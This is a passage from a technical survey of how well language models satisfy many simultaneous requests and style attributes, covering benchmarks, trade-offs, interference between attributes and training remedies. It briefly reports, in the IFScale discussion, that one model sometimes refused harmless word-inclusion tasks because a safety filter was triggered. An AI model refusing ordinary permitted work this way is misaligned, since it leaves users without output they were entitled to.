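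| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 54 | 20 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 74 | 39 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95 | 75 | 60 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-4o's average accuracy fell by only nine points, but that drop lowered its predicted joint accuracy by 34 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same accuracy as GPT-4o with one instruction but more than twice its joint accuracy with ten, because its load effect was smaller. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the method of separating the two effects applies to any model.

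Reasoning before answering reduced the decline. With ten instructions, o3-mini's joint accuracy rose from 53% at low reasoning effort to 78% at high effort. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached 38%, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. In an example from Harada and colleagues, R1's reasoning covers the instructions one at a time, with a plan for each.

### Some requests suffer more than others

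When adding requests lowers accuracy almost entirely on one of them, the average can hide the drop. Harada and colleagues also asked models for short Python programs with up to six rules of style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within 79 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in only 2% when five other rules were added. Its average accuracy over the six rules was 80%, but its joint accuracy was 1%. One of the other rules required the text of a software licence, so the model may have copied a standard notice whose lines were too long. GPT-4o followed all six rules in 68% of programs, which shows that the rules were compatible.

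In Vasileva's tests, accuracy fell more for structural constraints, such as exact numbers of words, sentences and paragraphs, than for lexical ones, such as required and forbidden words. Relative to their accuracy when requested alone, structural constraints lost 7.3 percentage points for each constraint added, and lexical constraints lost 3.6. Constraints within a category also differed. A ban on a single word succeeded 98% of the time alone and 87% in prompts with eight or more constraints, but accuracy on the acrostic, also classified as lexical, fell below half of its original level at six constraints.

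Accuracy tended to fall fastest on constraints that models often came close to meeting but did not fully meet. When asked never to repeat a word, for instance, models earned an average of 79% in partial credit but fully succeeded only 28% of the time. The size of this gap predicted the decline better than the constraint's category did (the correlation was −0.58). Vasileva takes the gap as a sign that the model understands the constraint but cannot keep track of it throughout the text. Banning a letter is an exception, because it has a large gap but accuracy fell little further. Most violations of the ban came in the first fifth of the response, which suggests that models often failed to apply it at all.

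Part of the measured decline in joint accuracy comes from the token limit used in the tests. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens per response, including any reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus was allowed 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. In a side experiment with a larger allowance, DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint accuracy fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three. More constraints can require more reasoning, so a tight limit makes accuracy fall faster than it would for a user who allows longer responses.

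A judge model can understate how much joint accuracy falls as instructions are added. Harada and colleagues scored the same kind of output with their program and with GPT-4o as a judge. With five instructions, joint accuracy was 57.4% according to the program and 81.5% according to the judge. With ten, it was 21.3% and 65.7%. The judge's figure fell by only 16 points, although the real loss was 36.

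### Hundreds and thousands of requests

Models can follow many more requests at once if all the requests are of one simple kind. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models for business reports containing between 10 and 500 given words. When there were 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Accuracy on this benchmark, called IFScale, fell differently across models. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to about 150 words and then declined, GPT-4.1 declined at a steady rate, and GPT-4o dropped steeply early on. Models with steep early drops levelled off at 7% to 15% accuracy.

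These figures are shares of words included, and joint accuracy would be far lower. If a model includes each of 500 words with a probability of 99%, fewer than one report in a hundred will contain them all. Even at 99.9%, only 61% will. The number of complete reports can therefore fall sharply even when the curve is almost flat up to 150 words.

The 2025 scores are out of date. In May 2026 the AI-monitoring company Arize repeated the test for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models produced curves similar to those of 2025, but newer models included all 500 requested words, so Arize extended the test to thousands. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and missed nearly half by 2,000. Some models also failed for reasons other than overlooking words. Claude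 Opus 4.7 sometimes refused because some word combinations triggered a safety filter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

GPT-5.5 could thus include thousands of required words but failed more than half of Vasileva's prompts with seven constraints. These results are compatible because a report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks about 50 of them, so it would fail a test that requires every word. Including a word is also among the requests that lose the least accuracy in Vasileva's data as constraints are added, since the model can include the word once and doesn't have to do anything more. An exact word count or a ban on repetition applies to the whole text, so any later change can break it.

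The number of requests a model can follow means little unless the requests are comparable. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, objects that earlier experiments changed the mixture and difficulty of instructions along with their number. Kutomanov proposes using only one kind of instruction, which is to replace one given word with another in a text that has no meaning. Each occurrence of the word is then a separate trial with one right answer. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, could follow 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only 18 or 19. The length of the text and the position of the word also affected accuracy, so there is no single limit even for instructions of the same kind.

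The 95% standard applies to individual replacements, and requests in the experiment averaged about 217 replacements each. At 95% accuracy per replacement, almost no response would be free of errors. The capacity would be much lower if whole responses had to be correct.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 varied, program-checked rules. According to Kutomanov, once there were 80 rules, practically no responses from any of the models followed all of them. None of these experiments covers models released since the autumn of 2026, which may be able to follow more requests at once.

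### Possible causes of the load effect

Harada and colleagues measured the decline but could not fully explain it. One proposed cause is a limited capacity to keep track of several things at once. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of changing values and had to report the latest value for each label. With text length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two labels and below 5% with 46. This suggests that adding items can cause difficulty even when the prompt gets no longer.

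Vasileva notes that the best models' limit of five or six constraints resembles estimates of human short-term memory, but does not claim a common mechanism. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the limit depends heavily on the type of request. GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words, which would not be possible with a capacity of about six items.

Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text for each new token, may be part of the cause. Vasileva cites a study by Lv and colleagues in which models spread their attention over all parts of a compound instruction, including those irrelevant at that moment. Directing attention to the relevant part recovered 6 to 10 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and performance improved, but most of the loss may have other causes.

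Tension between requests may also explain the decline. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested up to ten instructions at a time and found that growing tension and conflict were an important reason for it. Their score for the degree of conflict in a prompt explained the trends they observed. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which combines up to 20 instructions at random from a set of 24, likewise attributes the decline to interference. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini followed a request for JSON, a data format, and broke four other instructions by doing so.

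These findings seem to contradict Vasileva's, but the way requests were selected may explain much of the difference. Vasileva's compatibility rules prevent a response written entirely in JSON from being combined with 12 other constraints, including a required number of paragraphs. Random selection can combine such requests, so a study that excludes them in advance will find less conflict between requests.

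Without such a filter, conflicts would multiply quickly, because the number of pairs rises from one with two requests to 66 with twelve. Vasileva's compatibility check rejected about 32% of random sets of four, 82% of sets of eight and 98% of sets of twelve, roughly what we would expect if each pair had a 6% chance of being incompatible. On unfiltered sets of twelve, even a perfect model would have a joint accuracy of only about 2%. People rarely choose their requests at random, so ordinary prompts should contain fewer conflicts, but the number of pairs grows in the same way.

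### From word counts to sentiment and style

Most of this evidence concerns requests that a program can check. Vasileva excluded tone and meaning because a program cannot check them, and Harada and colleagues left semantic instructions to future work. But each added request is another chance to fail, whatever attribute it concerns.

Failures are less certain to be independent for style attributes. In Vasileva's data, pairs of constraints that depended on the same feature of the text were about twice as strongly correlated as other pairs (0.113 against 0.058, ignoring sign). Sentiment, formality and humour all depend on word choice. A shared feature makes failures on sentence counts coincide, but a word that helps one style attribute can harm another, as "awesome" can in a hotel review. Style failures may therefore tend to occur in different texts, which would push joint accuracy below the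 product of the individual accuracies. Lorandi and Belz found the product rule accurate to within two points for sentiment and topic, but those two attributes may conflict less over word choice than formality and humour do.

Requests for a general style may also tolerate small lapses better than exact counts or letter bans, which a single forbidden letter can break. A mostly formal review can remain formal despite one casual phrase. This advantage shrinks when the request specifies a degree of style, because one extra joke may turn a mildly humorous review into a very humorous one.

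Some direct evidence suggests that requests about meaning are about as hard as requests about format. In the agent prompts that Qi and colleagues collected, GPT-4o met 65.8% of formatting constraints and 56.5% of semantic ones, while Qwen3-32B met 57.7% and 62.5%. But their semantic category includes required keywords and completeness as well as tone, and they did not vary the number of constraints while keeping the task fixed. The figures therefore don't show whether accuracy on style falls faster or more slowly than accuracy on format as constraints are added.

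Kutomanov also describes the SEQUOR test, which uses constraints from real conversations, including some on style. Over 50 turns, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several at once. Adding constraints therefore seems to reduce accuracy even when they aren't artificial, although a model judged the results and the length of the conversation contributed to the decline.

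Programs usually can't check style, so a judge's leniency may go unnoticed and the measured decline in accuracy may be too small. When adding requests does reduce accuracy on style, the drop can be much larger than for constraints a program can check. Adding a sentiment request lowered the topic accuracy of Prior CTG, a prefix-based system, by 18 points. That is twice the drop in GPT-4o's average accuracy per instruction when the number of instructions rose from one to ten. The two systems impose requests in different ways, so the size of the drop may depend as much on the control method as on the number of requests.

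## Attributes that weaken, help or exclude one another

An average over many requests can show that accuracy falls, but not which attributes interfere with each other. Some pairs do not interfere, some are easier to achieve together, and some cannot occur in the same text.

### Four relations between two attributes

Two attributes are independent if requesting one does not change how well a method controls the other. For example, replacing "excellent" with "dreadful" in "The breakfast was excellent" makes the sentiment negative without changing the topic.

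One attribute helps another if requesting it makes the other easier to achieve. A guest who writes "I would be most grateful if you could bring fresh towels" to be polite has also written a formal sentence.

Interference makes a method fail to combine attributes that are compatible. For example, a model asked for a positive and funny hotel review might write "The breakfast was so good that the rest of the hotel should be ashamed," which is funny but insults the hotel. A review can be both positive and funny, as in "The breakfast was so good that I set an alarm on holiday."

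Attributes conflict when no text can satisfy all of them. For example, a review can't contain the word "breakfast" and also avoid the letter "e", because "breakfast" contains an "e".

One acceptable text with both attributes is enough to show that they don't conflict, whether it was written by a person, a stronger model or the same model on its tenth attempt. If such a text exists, the method is at fault for not producing one. A long search that finds nothing doesn't establish a conflict, because it may have missed a text that exists. That takes a proof, like the one about the letter in "breakfast". Style attributes rarely allow such a proof, and the answer can depend on what counts as acceptable. A formal review with a joke in a postscript might satisfy one reader and annoy another.

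How two attributes interact can also depend on their values. Lorandi and Belz found that every system did worst when combining a sentiment with the topic of business, although business may be a hard topic to control on its own.

### Trade-offs of degree

A text can be both humorous and formal, but perhaps not extremely humorous and extremely formal. More of one attribute then leaves less room for the other. Suppose a hotel has six drafts of a review, each scored from 0 to 4 on both attributes:

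| Draft | Humour | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 0 |

If the hotel wants a draft that is as funny and as formal as possible, it can discard A, because B is funnier and equally formal, and D, because C is more formal and equally funny. Among the remaining drafts, B, C, E and F, any draft that is funnier than another is also less formal. These four drafts form the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

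A model that produces D could have done better, since C is more formal and no less humorous. A model that produces C may have reached the limit. If C really were the limit and the hotel had asked for level 3 of both, the two requirements would conflict, even though humour and formality are compatible at lower levels.

But the front contains only the best drafts found so far. A draft with level 3 of both attributes would beat C and E and show that the request is possible. An observed trade-off can therefore result from the writers' limits, even when the language allows a better draft.

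### Six style attributes in three pairs

Labroo and colleagues tested whether a second request weakens control over the degree of an attribute. They chose three pairs of attributes that they expected to be separable: humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. The main models were Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen3 (14 billion). Each model did three tasks, with 75 examples per task: arguing for a claim, continuing a short story, and describing structured data, such as a sportsman's name and team.

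For each example, a model wrote five texts, one for each level from 0 to 4 of the attribute under test. In the simplest condition, the prompt specified only that attribute. In another, it also specified a second attribute, at the same level in all five texts. The researchers repeated this for every level of the second attribute and averaged the results. In the last condition, the level of the second attribute varied at random from text to text. The score was the rank correlation between the requested order of the texts and their judged order.

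The table shows some of the contrasts.

| Attribute (second attribute), task | Model | Alone | Second fixed | Second varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness), structured data | Llama | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| | Gemma | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| | Qwen | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Persuasiveness (humour), structured data | Qwen | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Clarity (politeness), arguments | Gemma | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
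| | Qwen | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Clarity (politeness), stories | Gemma | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Formality (assertiveness), stories | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With the second attribute fixed, the average correlation fell in 52 of the 54 combinations of attribute, task and model. The mean fall was 0.25 for Llama, 0.18 for Gemma and 0.08 for Qwen. Some of the smaller falls could be chance. Qwen's loss of control over humour in descriptions of structured data was not statistically significant in either condition, but its loss of control over persuasiveness was far too large to be chance. The significance test gives great weight to perfectly ordered sets of texts, and Qwen had ordered texts by persuasiveness almost perfectly when that was the only attribute requested.

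Labroo and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine attributes that should be separable. They justify their choice of attribute pairs partly with earlier factor analyses, which use statistics to find measurements that vary together. But the analyses they cite for assertiveness come from questionnaires about people's behaviour, so they don't establish that writers can freely vary the assertiveness and formality of a text. The paper also argues, more modestly, that users can tell the attributes apart and may want to set them separately. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that an acceptable text exists for every combination they request.

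The scores for each fixed level help distinguish a real trade-off from a failure to handle two requests. When Gemma wrote arguments, its correlation for persuasiveness was 0.98 when that was the only attribute requested, 0.96 when the prompt also asked for no humour, and 0.77 when it asked for humour at level 2 or 4. Mentioning a second attribute therefore barely reduced control over persuasiveness, but requiring the text to be funny weakened it. A trade-off would produce this pattern, but interference between the two requests could too.

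Llama shows the reverse pattern, which a trade-off cannot easily explain. If persuasiveness makes humour harder to control, humour should be easiest to control when persuasiveness is absent. In arguments, Llama's correlation for humour was 0.32 with persuasiveness at level 0 and 0.60 at level 4. The correlation was also higher at level 4 in stories (0.47, up from 0.24) and structured data (0.44, up from 0.19). Llama may have confused the two levels in the prompt, or written persuasively whenever the prompt mentioned persuasiveness.

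One published example passes the test for interference. Llama had to argue for better protection of online privacy with no humour and persuasiveness at level 3. It compared modern life to an episode of "Big Brother", "minus the cool prize money". When the only request was persuasiveness at level 3, Llama argued for the same claim without a joke. It could therefore write a serious and persuasive text, and the request for no humour seems to have made the text funnier.

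Asking for level 0 of one attribute may really conflict with controlling another. When Gemma described structured data, its correlation for politeness was 0.97 with politeness controlled alone, between 0.78 and 0.94 with clarity fixed at level 1 or higher, and 0.42 when the text had to have no clarity. Qwen's correlation was also lowest at that point, at 0.58. Readers who cannot understand a text may be unable to distinguish five degrees of politeness in it. The judge could have had the same difficulty, so the low scores don't prove that the texts were impossible to write. Similarly, Gemma's correlation for assertiveness was 0.28 when the text had to have no formality and at least 0.74 at every other level of formality.

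A rank correlation can also miss a trade-off entirely. If a persuasive argument can only have humour between levels 0 and 2, a model can still score 1 by writing five texts in the right order of humour within that range.

Labroo and colleagues also tested models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On average, adding a second attribute reduced control about as much in the four-billion-parameter Gemma as in the larger one, but in some cases the smaller model lost much more. When assertiveness was added, its correlation for formality in descriptions of structured data fell from 0.90 to 0.30, while the larger model's fell from 0.93 to 0.77. The larger model's score shows that much of the smaller model's loss in this case was avoidable. Today's leading models may lose less control than any of these, but this study has no evidence on them.

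### Several numerical targets in one text

With numerical targets, researchers can measure how far a text is from the requested amount. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts to change their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A program measured all four attributes and converted each to a scale from 0 to 1. In the main test, each request was to change three attributes and leave the fourth as it was. The prompts described the changes in phrases such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer" rather than in numbers, and the scoring allowed for this vagueness.

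The measure treats a text as a point and a request as a movement to another point. Suppose a text starts at 0.4 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text at 0.6 for both. The distance from the target is:

√((0.7 − 0.6)² + (0.4 − 0.6)²) ≈ 0.22

Part of this error is a shortfall, because difficulty rose by 0.2 instead of the requested 0.3. The rest is a side effect, an unrequested rise of 0.2 in formality. Chang and colleagues measure side effects by dividing the unwanted movement by the total movement, which gives 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71.

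Real models had side effects of about this size. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a median side effect of 0.72 and a median distance from the target of 0.45. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was only slightly closer to the target, at 0.43, while choosing levels at random would have given a distance of 0.77. Larger models tended to get closer to the requested size of a change, but their side effects were hardly smaller.

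When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama tended to make it more formal as well. It did worse when difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions (median distance 0.54) than when they had to move in the same direction (0.40). The two attributes often go together in ordinary writing, so the model may have learned the association from its training data.

The formulas allow reading difficulty and formality to vary separately. Reading difficulty depends on the number of words per sentence and syllables per word, while formality depends on parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise formality, and pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. For example, the sentence "Honestly, I never really understood whatever she was enthusiastically explaining to everybody yesterday evening" has 14 words and about 35 syllables, which puts its reading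 difficulty above the nineteenth year of American schooling. It also scores as very informal, because most of its words are pronouns, verbs and adverbs. Most adults would understand it easily, which shows a weakness of the formulas.

Some of the errors were avoidable. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama wrote four versions and a program chose the one closest to the target, the distance was 0.40, which was better than a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The model could therefore produce better texts, but rarely did. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, Chang and colleagues trained the same Llama by reinforcement learning, rewarding texts that came closer to the target. The mean distance fell from 0.30 to 0.12, so most of the original error in that test did not come from a conflict between the two attributes.

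The training also removed the gap in side effects between requests for changes in the same direction and in opposite directions, but mainly by making the easier, same-direction requests worse. Their mean side effects rose from 0.22 to 0.32, while those of opposite-direction requests fell only from 0.33 to 0.32. The untrained model may have looked better than it was, because it often changed very little. In that test's main evaluation, it returned 13% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects but ignores the request.

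Newer commercial models still have trouble with numerical targets. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash for passages with a given length and one of five reading levels. With help from a program that rejected texts of the wrong length, the passages were within about a tenth of the target length on average, but only 21% to 32% had the requested reading level. Passages for the two easiest levels tended to be too easy, and those for the other three too hard, by as much as 11.6 school years.

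When Zhou and colleagues had models edit existing passages in small steps, with a program checking the reading level after each step, between 92% and 99% of passages reached the target. The two models that took part in both experiments improved from 32% to 92% and from 21% to 99%. This rules out conflict for most of the reading levels, but not between reading level and length, because the editing experiment did not check length. The researchers also didn't request a reading level without a length, so the low scores may not come from combining the two. All three models in the first experiment are smaller, faster versions of their companies' products, and stronger models might do better.

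The same study contains a likely example of true conflict. Zhou and colleagues measure reading level with four formulas and report that often no text can satisfy all four within a narrow band. Two of the formulas count syllables and the other two count letters, so a word like "area", with three syllables but only four letters, affects them differently. The researchers avoided the problem by targeting the average of the four.

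### Forty attributes at once

Adding requests does not always make the others harder to satisfy. *LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2024) controlled up to 40 measurable attributes of a text, including its number of sentences, its share of different words, its number of dependent clauses and the age at which people typically learn its vocabulary. It took each set of targets from a real text of at most 100 tokens, so every set was achievable and any error came from the method.

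LingGen builds on OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta. A separate network, the encoder, converts the target values into a single vector. LingGen adds this vector to the marker that opens the text, and the model's attention mechanism carries the information to later words. During training, the model learns to predict a text given its attribute values.

A model trained only with all 40 values might fail when a user supplies three. Elgaar and Amiri therefore hid some of the values in each training example. They drew the hidden share x, between 0 and 1, from this probability distribution:

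p(x) = b / (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) × 1 / (1 + x)ᵇ⁺¹

Setting b to 5 makes it much more common to hide a small share of the values than a large one. About three quarters of examples have at most 30% of their values hidden, and about a tenth have more than half hidden. The model trains mostly on nearly complete sets, but it also learns to work with only a few targets.

The table shows the mean squared error per attribute, in units that make the attributes comparable. PTG, another trained system, puts a learned representation of the targets before the text. BOLT leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its scores for each token during generation.

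| System | 1 target | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingGen | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| PTG | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| BOLT | 1.24 | 1.96 | 2.19 | 2.42 | 2.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction | 4.22 | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.36 | 3.11 |
| OPT-350M, no control | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 |

BOLT became less accurate as targets were added, as usually happens, but LingGen was more accurate with 40 targets than with one. This can happen because targets from the same text carry information about each other. For example, the number of words and the number of sentences together determine the average sentence length. PTG's accuracy rose even more, and it was more accurate than LingGen with 40 targets. However, it was less accurate than the uncontrolled model with one or ten targets, and only marginally more accurate with five.

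LingGen's control was still far from exact. Its mean error over the five columns was 1.08. A text with the average value of every attribute would score about 1, and two unrelated texts would be expected to score 2. LingGen did much better than its mean on some attributes. Its texts missed the target word count by an average of 1.8 words, compared with 14.1 for the uncontrolled model. Large misses on a few other attributes may account for much of the mean error. The results also don't include joint accuracy, so we don't know how often a single text came close on all 40 attributes.

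Elgaar and Amiri then measured how controlling one attribute, j, affects the error on another, i:

Effect of j on i = (mean squared error on i when j is controlled) − (mean squared error on i when j is not controlled)

If a target for the number of sentences (j) lowers the error on sentence length (i) from 1.2 to 0.9, the effect is −0.3. The effect is negative when j helps i and positive when it hurts i. The researchers ran the test eight times with 2,000 texts, choosing 20 of the 40 attributes at random in each run.

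Many of the helpful pairs were related by definition. A target for the number of sentences improved control of words, letters and syllables per sentence. A target for words per sentence improved control of the total numbers of words and syllables. Controlling the estimated reading time improved control of related attributes: word length, the number of characters and the sophistication of the vocabulary. Less obviously, controlling the number of numerals improved control of sophisticated words, perhaps because texts with measurements tend to use technical vocabulary.

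Controlling the share of distinct words in the text did the most harm, increasing the error on total length, readability and the typical age at which people learn the words. A long text with simple vocabulary has to repeat words, which conflicts with a target for variety. Setting a target for the number of sentences also made it harder to control the number of dependent clauses.

Elgaar and Amiri call these harmful effects conflicts, but they are interference in the sense used here, because a real text had met all the targets. The same tensions could become true conflicts if a user chose the values freely. The individual effects also need caution, because with 1,560 ordered pairs of attributes, about 78 would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. The published chart scales the effects separately for each affected attribute, so it shows what hurts an attribute most but not whether the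 harm is large.

### What models give up when a request is impossible

If two requests conflict, a model has to give up at least one. Vasileva included 444 impossible prompts in the benchmark of program-checked constraints, each with a proof that no text could satisfy it. Some contained two constraints that always contradict each other, such as a ban on digits and a requirement for numbers with a given sum. Others combined constraints that conflict only at certain values, such as a limit of three sentences and an acrostic on a five-letter word. No model passed any of these prompts, so the checking programs never wrongly accepted a response to them.

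When two constraints directly contradicted each other, models tended to violate the same one. The table shows how often models met each constraint in the impossible prompts and, in brackets, how often they met it when it was the only request.

| Constraint more often kept | Met | Constraint more often given up | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include given words | 73–100% (98%) | Avoid a letter | 0–7% (47%) |
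| Use no digits | 84–91% (99%) | Include numbers with a given sum | 0% (49%) |
| Use no digits | 84–91% (99%) | Include equations | 4% (88%) |
| Alternate long and short sentences | 56% (87%) | Make sentence lengths change steadily in one direction | 7% (52%) |
| Put animals in order | 33% (65%) | Avoid the letter "r" | 7% (47%) |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 62% (86%) | Never repeat a word | 2% (47%) |

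Vasileva describes the first four rows as three rules: models tend to include specific words rather than avoid a letter, obey a prohibition rather than meet a requirement, and use natural sentence patterns rather than artificial ones. When the prompt contained two to six further constraints, models still included the words 82% to 89% of the time and avoided the letter at most 4% of the time.

The last two rows surprised Vasileva because models kept the constraints that usually lose more accuracy as requests are added. In the animal example, every name contained an "r", so no list could satisfy both constraints. Vasileva suggests something like a sunk-cost effect, in which a model solves the harder puzzle and then holds on to the result. Each of these two results comes from only three prompts, and Vasileva says they need replication.

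In every row of the table, models kept the constraint that they met more often when it was the only request. A possible, simpler explanation is that they had no preference between the two and failed more often at the harder one. In the animal example, 60% of responses met neither constraint, which suggests that many models were not deliberately choosing between them. Ability alone can't explain everything, though. Models included equations 88% of the time without a competing request, but only 4% of the time when the prompt also banned digits.

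In 389 of the 444 impossible prompts, the contradiction involved a larger set of constraints, and a model could drop several of them. Models most often met the constraints that need little attention. They avoided a forbidden word in 90% to 100% of these cases, but achieved an exact word count in only 2% to 7%. A user who makes an impossible request may therefore get text that breaks more than the one constraint that had to be broken. These figures cover only which constraints the text met, not how often a model warned the user that the request was impossible.

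## Combinations missing from the training data

A requested combination of attributes can be possible but unlike anything in the controller's training texts. The controller then has to combine the attributes without examples of how they go together, and it may fail even though it handles each one well separately.

### How combinations multiply

If each attribute j has vⱼ possible values, the number of combinations of k attributes is:

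v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

Five attributes with three values each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and ten make 59,049. Suppose a hotel chain has 24,300 labelled reviews, spread as evenly as possible across the combinations. Each value of each attribute has 8,100 examples, however many attributes there are. But with five attributes each combination has only 100 examples, and with ten more than half of the combinations have none.

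Real reviews are spread unevenly across combinations of attributes, which makes the shortage worse. If five unrelated attributes each have a value that occurs in 5% of texts, those five values will occur together in about one text in 3.2 million.

A training set can therefore include every value and still miss nearly every combination. In the example with 243 combinations, three are enough to include all 15 values. Producing the other 240 requires what researchers call compositional generalisation.

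### How one attribute comes to imply another

Before a combination disappears from the data, it usually becomes rare, and this already causes trouble. Suppose the hotel chain has 1,000 reviews with these counts:

| | Serious | Humorous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Casual | 200 | 300 | 500 |

A developer trains one prefix on the 500 formal reviews. Training adjusts the prefix to make these reviews more probable, and 96% of them are serious, so it learns to avoid jokes as well as slang. A second prefix, trained on the 320 humorous reviews, learns to be casual as well, because 94% of its examples are. Because of these imbalances in the data, when the developer uses both prefixes together, the first makes the text less humorous and the second makes it less formal.

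Labelling every review for both attributes helps, because the model can then learn that formality and humour vary separately. But the training data still contains only 20 examples of formal humour. If there were none, two rules would fit the data equally well: formal reviews use formal words, or formal reviews use formal words and contain no jokes. The model would produce formal humour only if something else about it favoured the first rule.

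The simplest remedy is to train on the rare examples more often. Repeating each of the 20 formal, humorous reviews 24 times would make half of the formal training examples humorous. This would remove the association between the attributes, but the training data would still contain only 20 different formal, humorous reviews.

### MAGIC and correlated attributes

In *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how such a skew affects control. They point out that news about world affairs and business tends to be negative because it often concerns war or inflation. In their experiment, each system had to produce non-toxic text with a given sentiment on one of four news topics. In the imbalanced condition, 70% of the training articles on every topic were negative and 30% were positive. The balanced condition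 used an existing dataset without this skew.

Their own method, MAGIC, creates artificial examples of the rarer combinations. It does not write new articles, but works with vectors that represent them:

1. A network reads an article and extracts two vectors, one for its topic and one for its sentiment. Their sum represents the whole article.
2. To represent positive business news, MAGIC takes the topic vector of a negative business article and adds the sentiment vector of a positive article. Liu and colleagues call the result counterfactual, because it stands for an article that nobody wrote.
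3. The counterfactual vectors join the real ones in training, so positive and negative news count equally for each topic.
4. Another network turns a vector into a prefix, which steers a frozen GPT-2.

Swapping sentiment vectors works only if they contain no information about the topic. MAGIC encourages this separation with two requirements. If the replacement sentiment vector comes from an article with the same sentiment, GPT-2 must still be able to reproduce the original article. If it comes from an article with the opposite sentiment, the sum must lie close to the average of the real articles with that topic and sentiment. The second requirement needs at least a few real examples, so MAGIC can strengthen a rare combination but could not use this step for one that is absent from the training data.

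The table shows scores in percent for four of the nine systems, averaged over the three attributes. Distributional Lens is a prefix-based method, like Prior CTG.

| System | Imbalanced data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| Distributional Lens | 83.8 | 87.4 |
| Prior CTG | 86.2 | 92.2 |
| MAGIC | 92.6 | 92.9 |

Seven of the eight earlier methods did worse with imbalanced data. Most of them lost accuracy on positive news, which was rare in training, while GeDi and Distributional Lens improved on negative news, which was common. Other differences between the two datasets could have changed the averages but would be less likely to produce this pattern. The skew was mild compared with the one in the hotel example, but it still lowered Prior CTG's score by six points.

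MAGIC lost almost nothing. It trains on counterfactual vectors and also creates them for the requested combination when it generates a text, and the second step contributed more. Without the training step, MAGIC's score with imbalanced data fell only from 92.6% to 90.5%, while leaving out the generation step reduced it to 86.9%, barely above Prior CTG. MAGIC's texts were less fluent than Prior CTG's, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model) of 43 with imbalanced data, compared with 34.

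Topic and sentiment were also not fully separated. Texts about world affairs scored 90.7% for topic with their own sentiment vector, but 74.9% with one taken from business news, evidently because the sentiment vectors from business news still contained some information about topic. Liu and colleagues also found that negative sentiment was easier to produce than positive sentiment on every topic. They attribute this to biases GPT-2 acquired in its original training, which balancing the controller's data does not remove.

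ChatGPT, which had none of this special training, scored 92.5% on the same task, almost the same as MAGIC. It controlled sentiment better (97.4%) and topic worse (83.5%).

### Withholding combinations on purpose

A skewed dataset still contains some examples of every combination. To find out what happens when there are none, researchers have to withhold combinations from training and then request them. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, did this with four collections of reviews, which together form a benchmark called CompMCTG:

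| Dataset | Attributes | Combinations | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fyelp (restaurants) | sentiment, cuisine, tense, gender of reviewer | 40 | 70,000 |
| Amazon (products) | sentiment, type of product | 12 | 120,000 |
| Yelp (businesses) | sentiment, tense, singular or plural | 8 | 24,000 |
| Mixture (films, hotels, tablets, cars) | sentiment, subject | 8 | 4,800 |

Every combination had the same number of texts, so none was rarer than another until the researchers removed some combinations. The easiest test withholds one combination, and they repeated it for each one in turn. A harder test withholds half of them. The hardest keeps the fewest combinations that include every attribute value at least once, which is 5 out of 40 for Fyelp.

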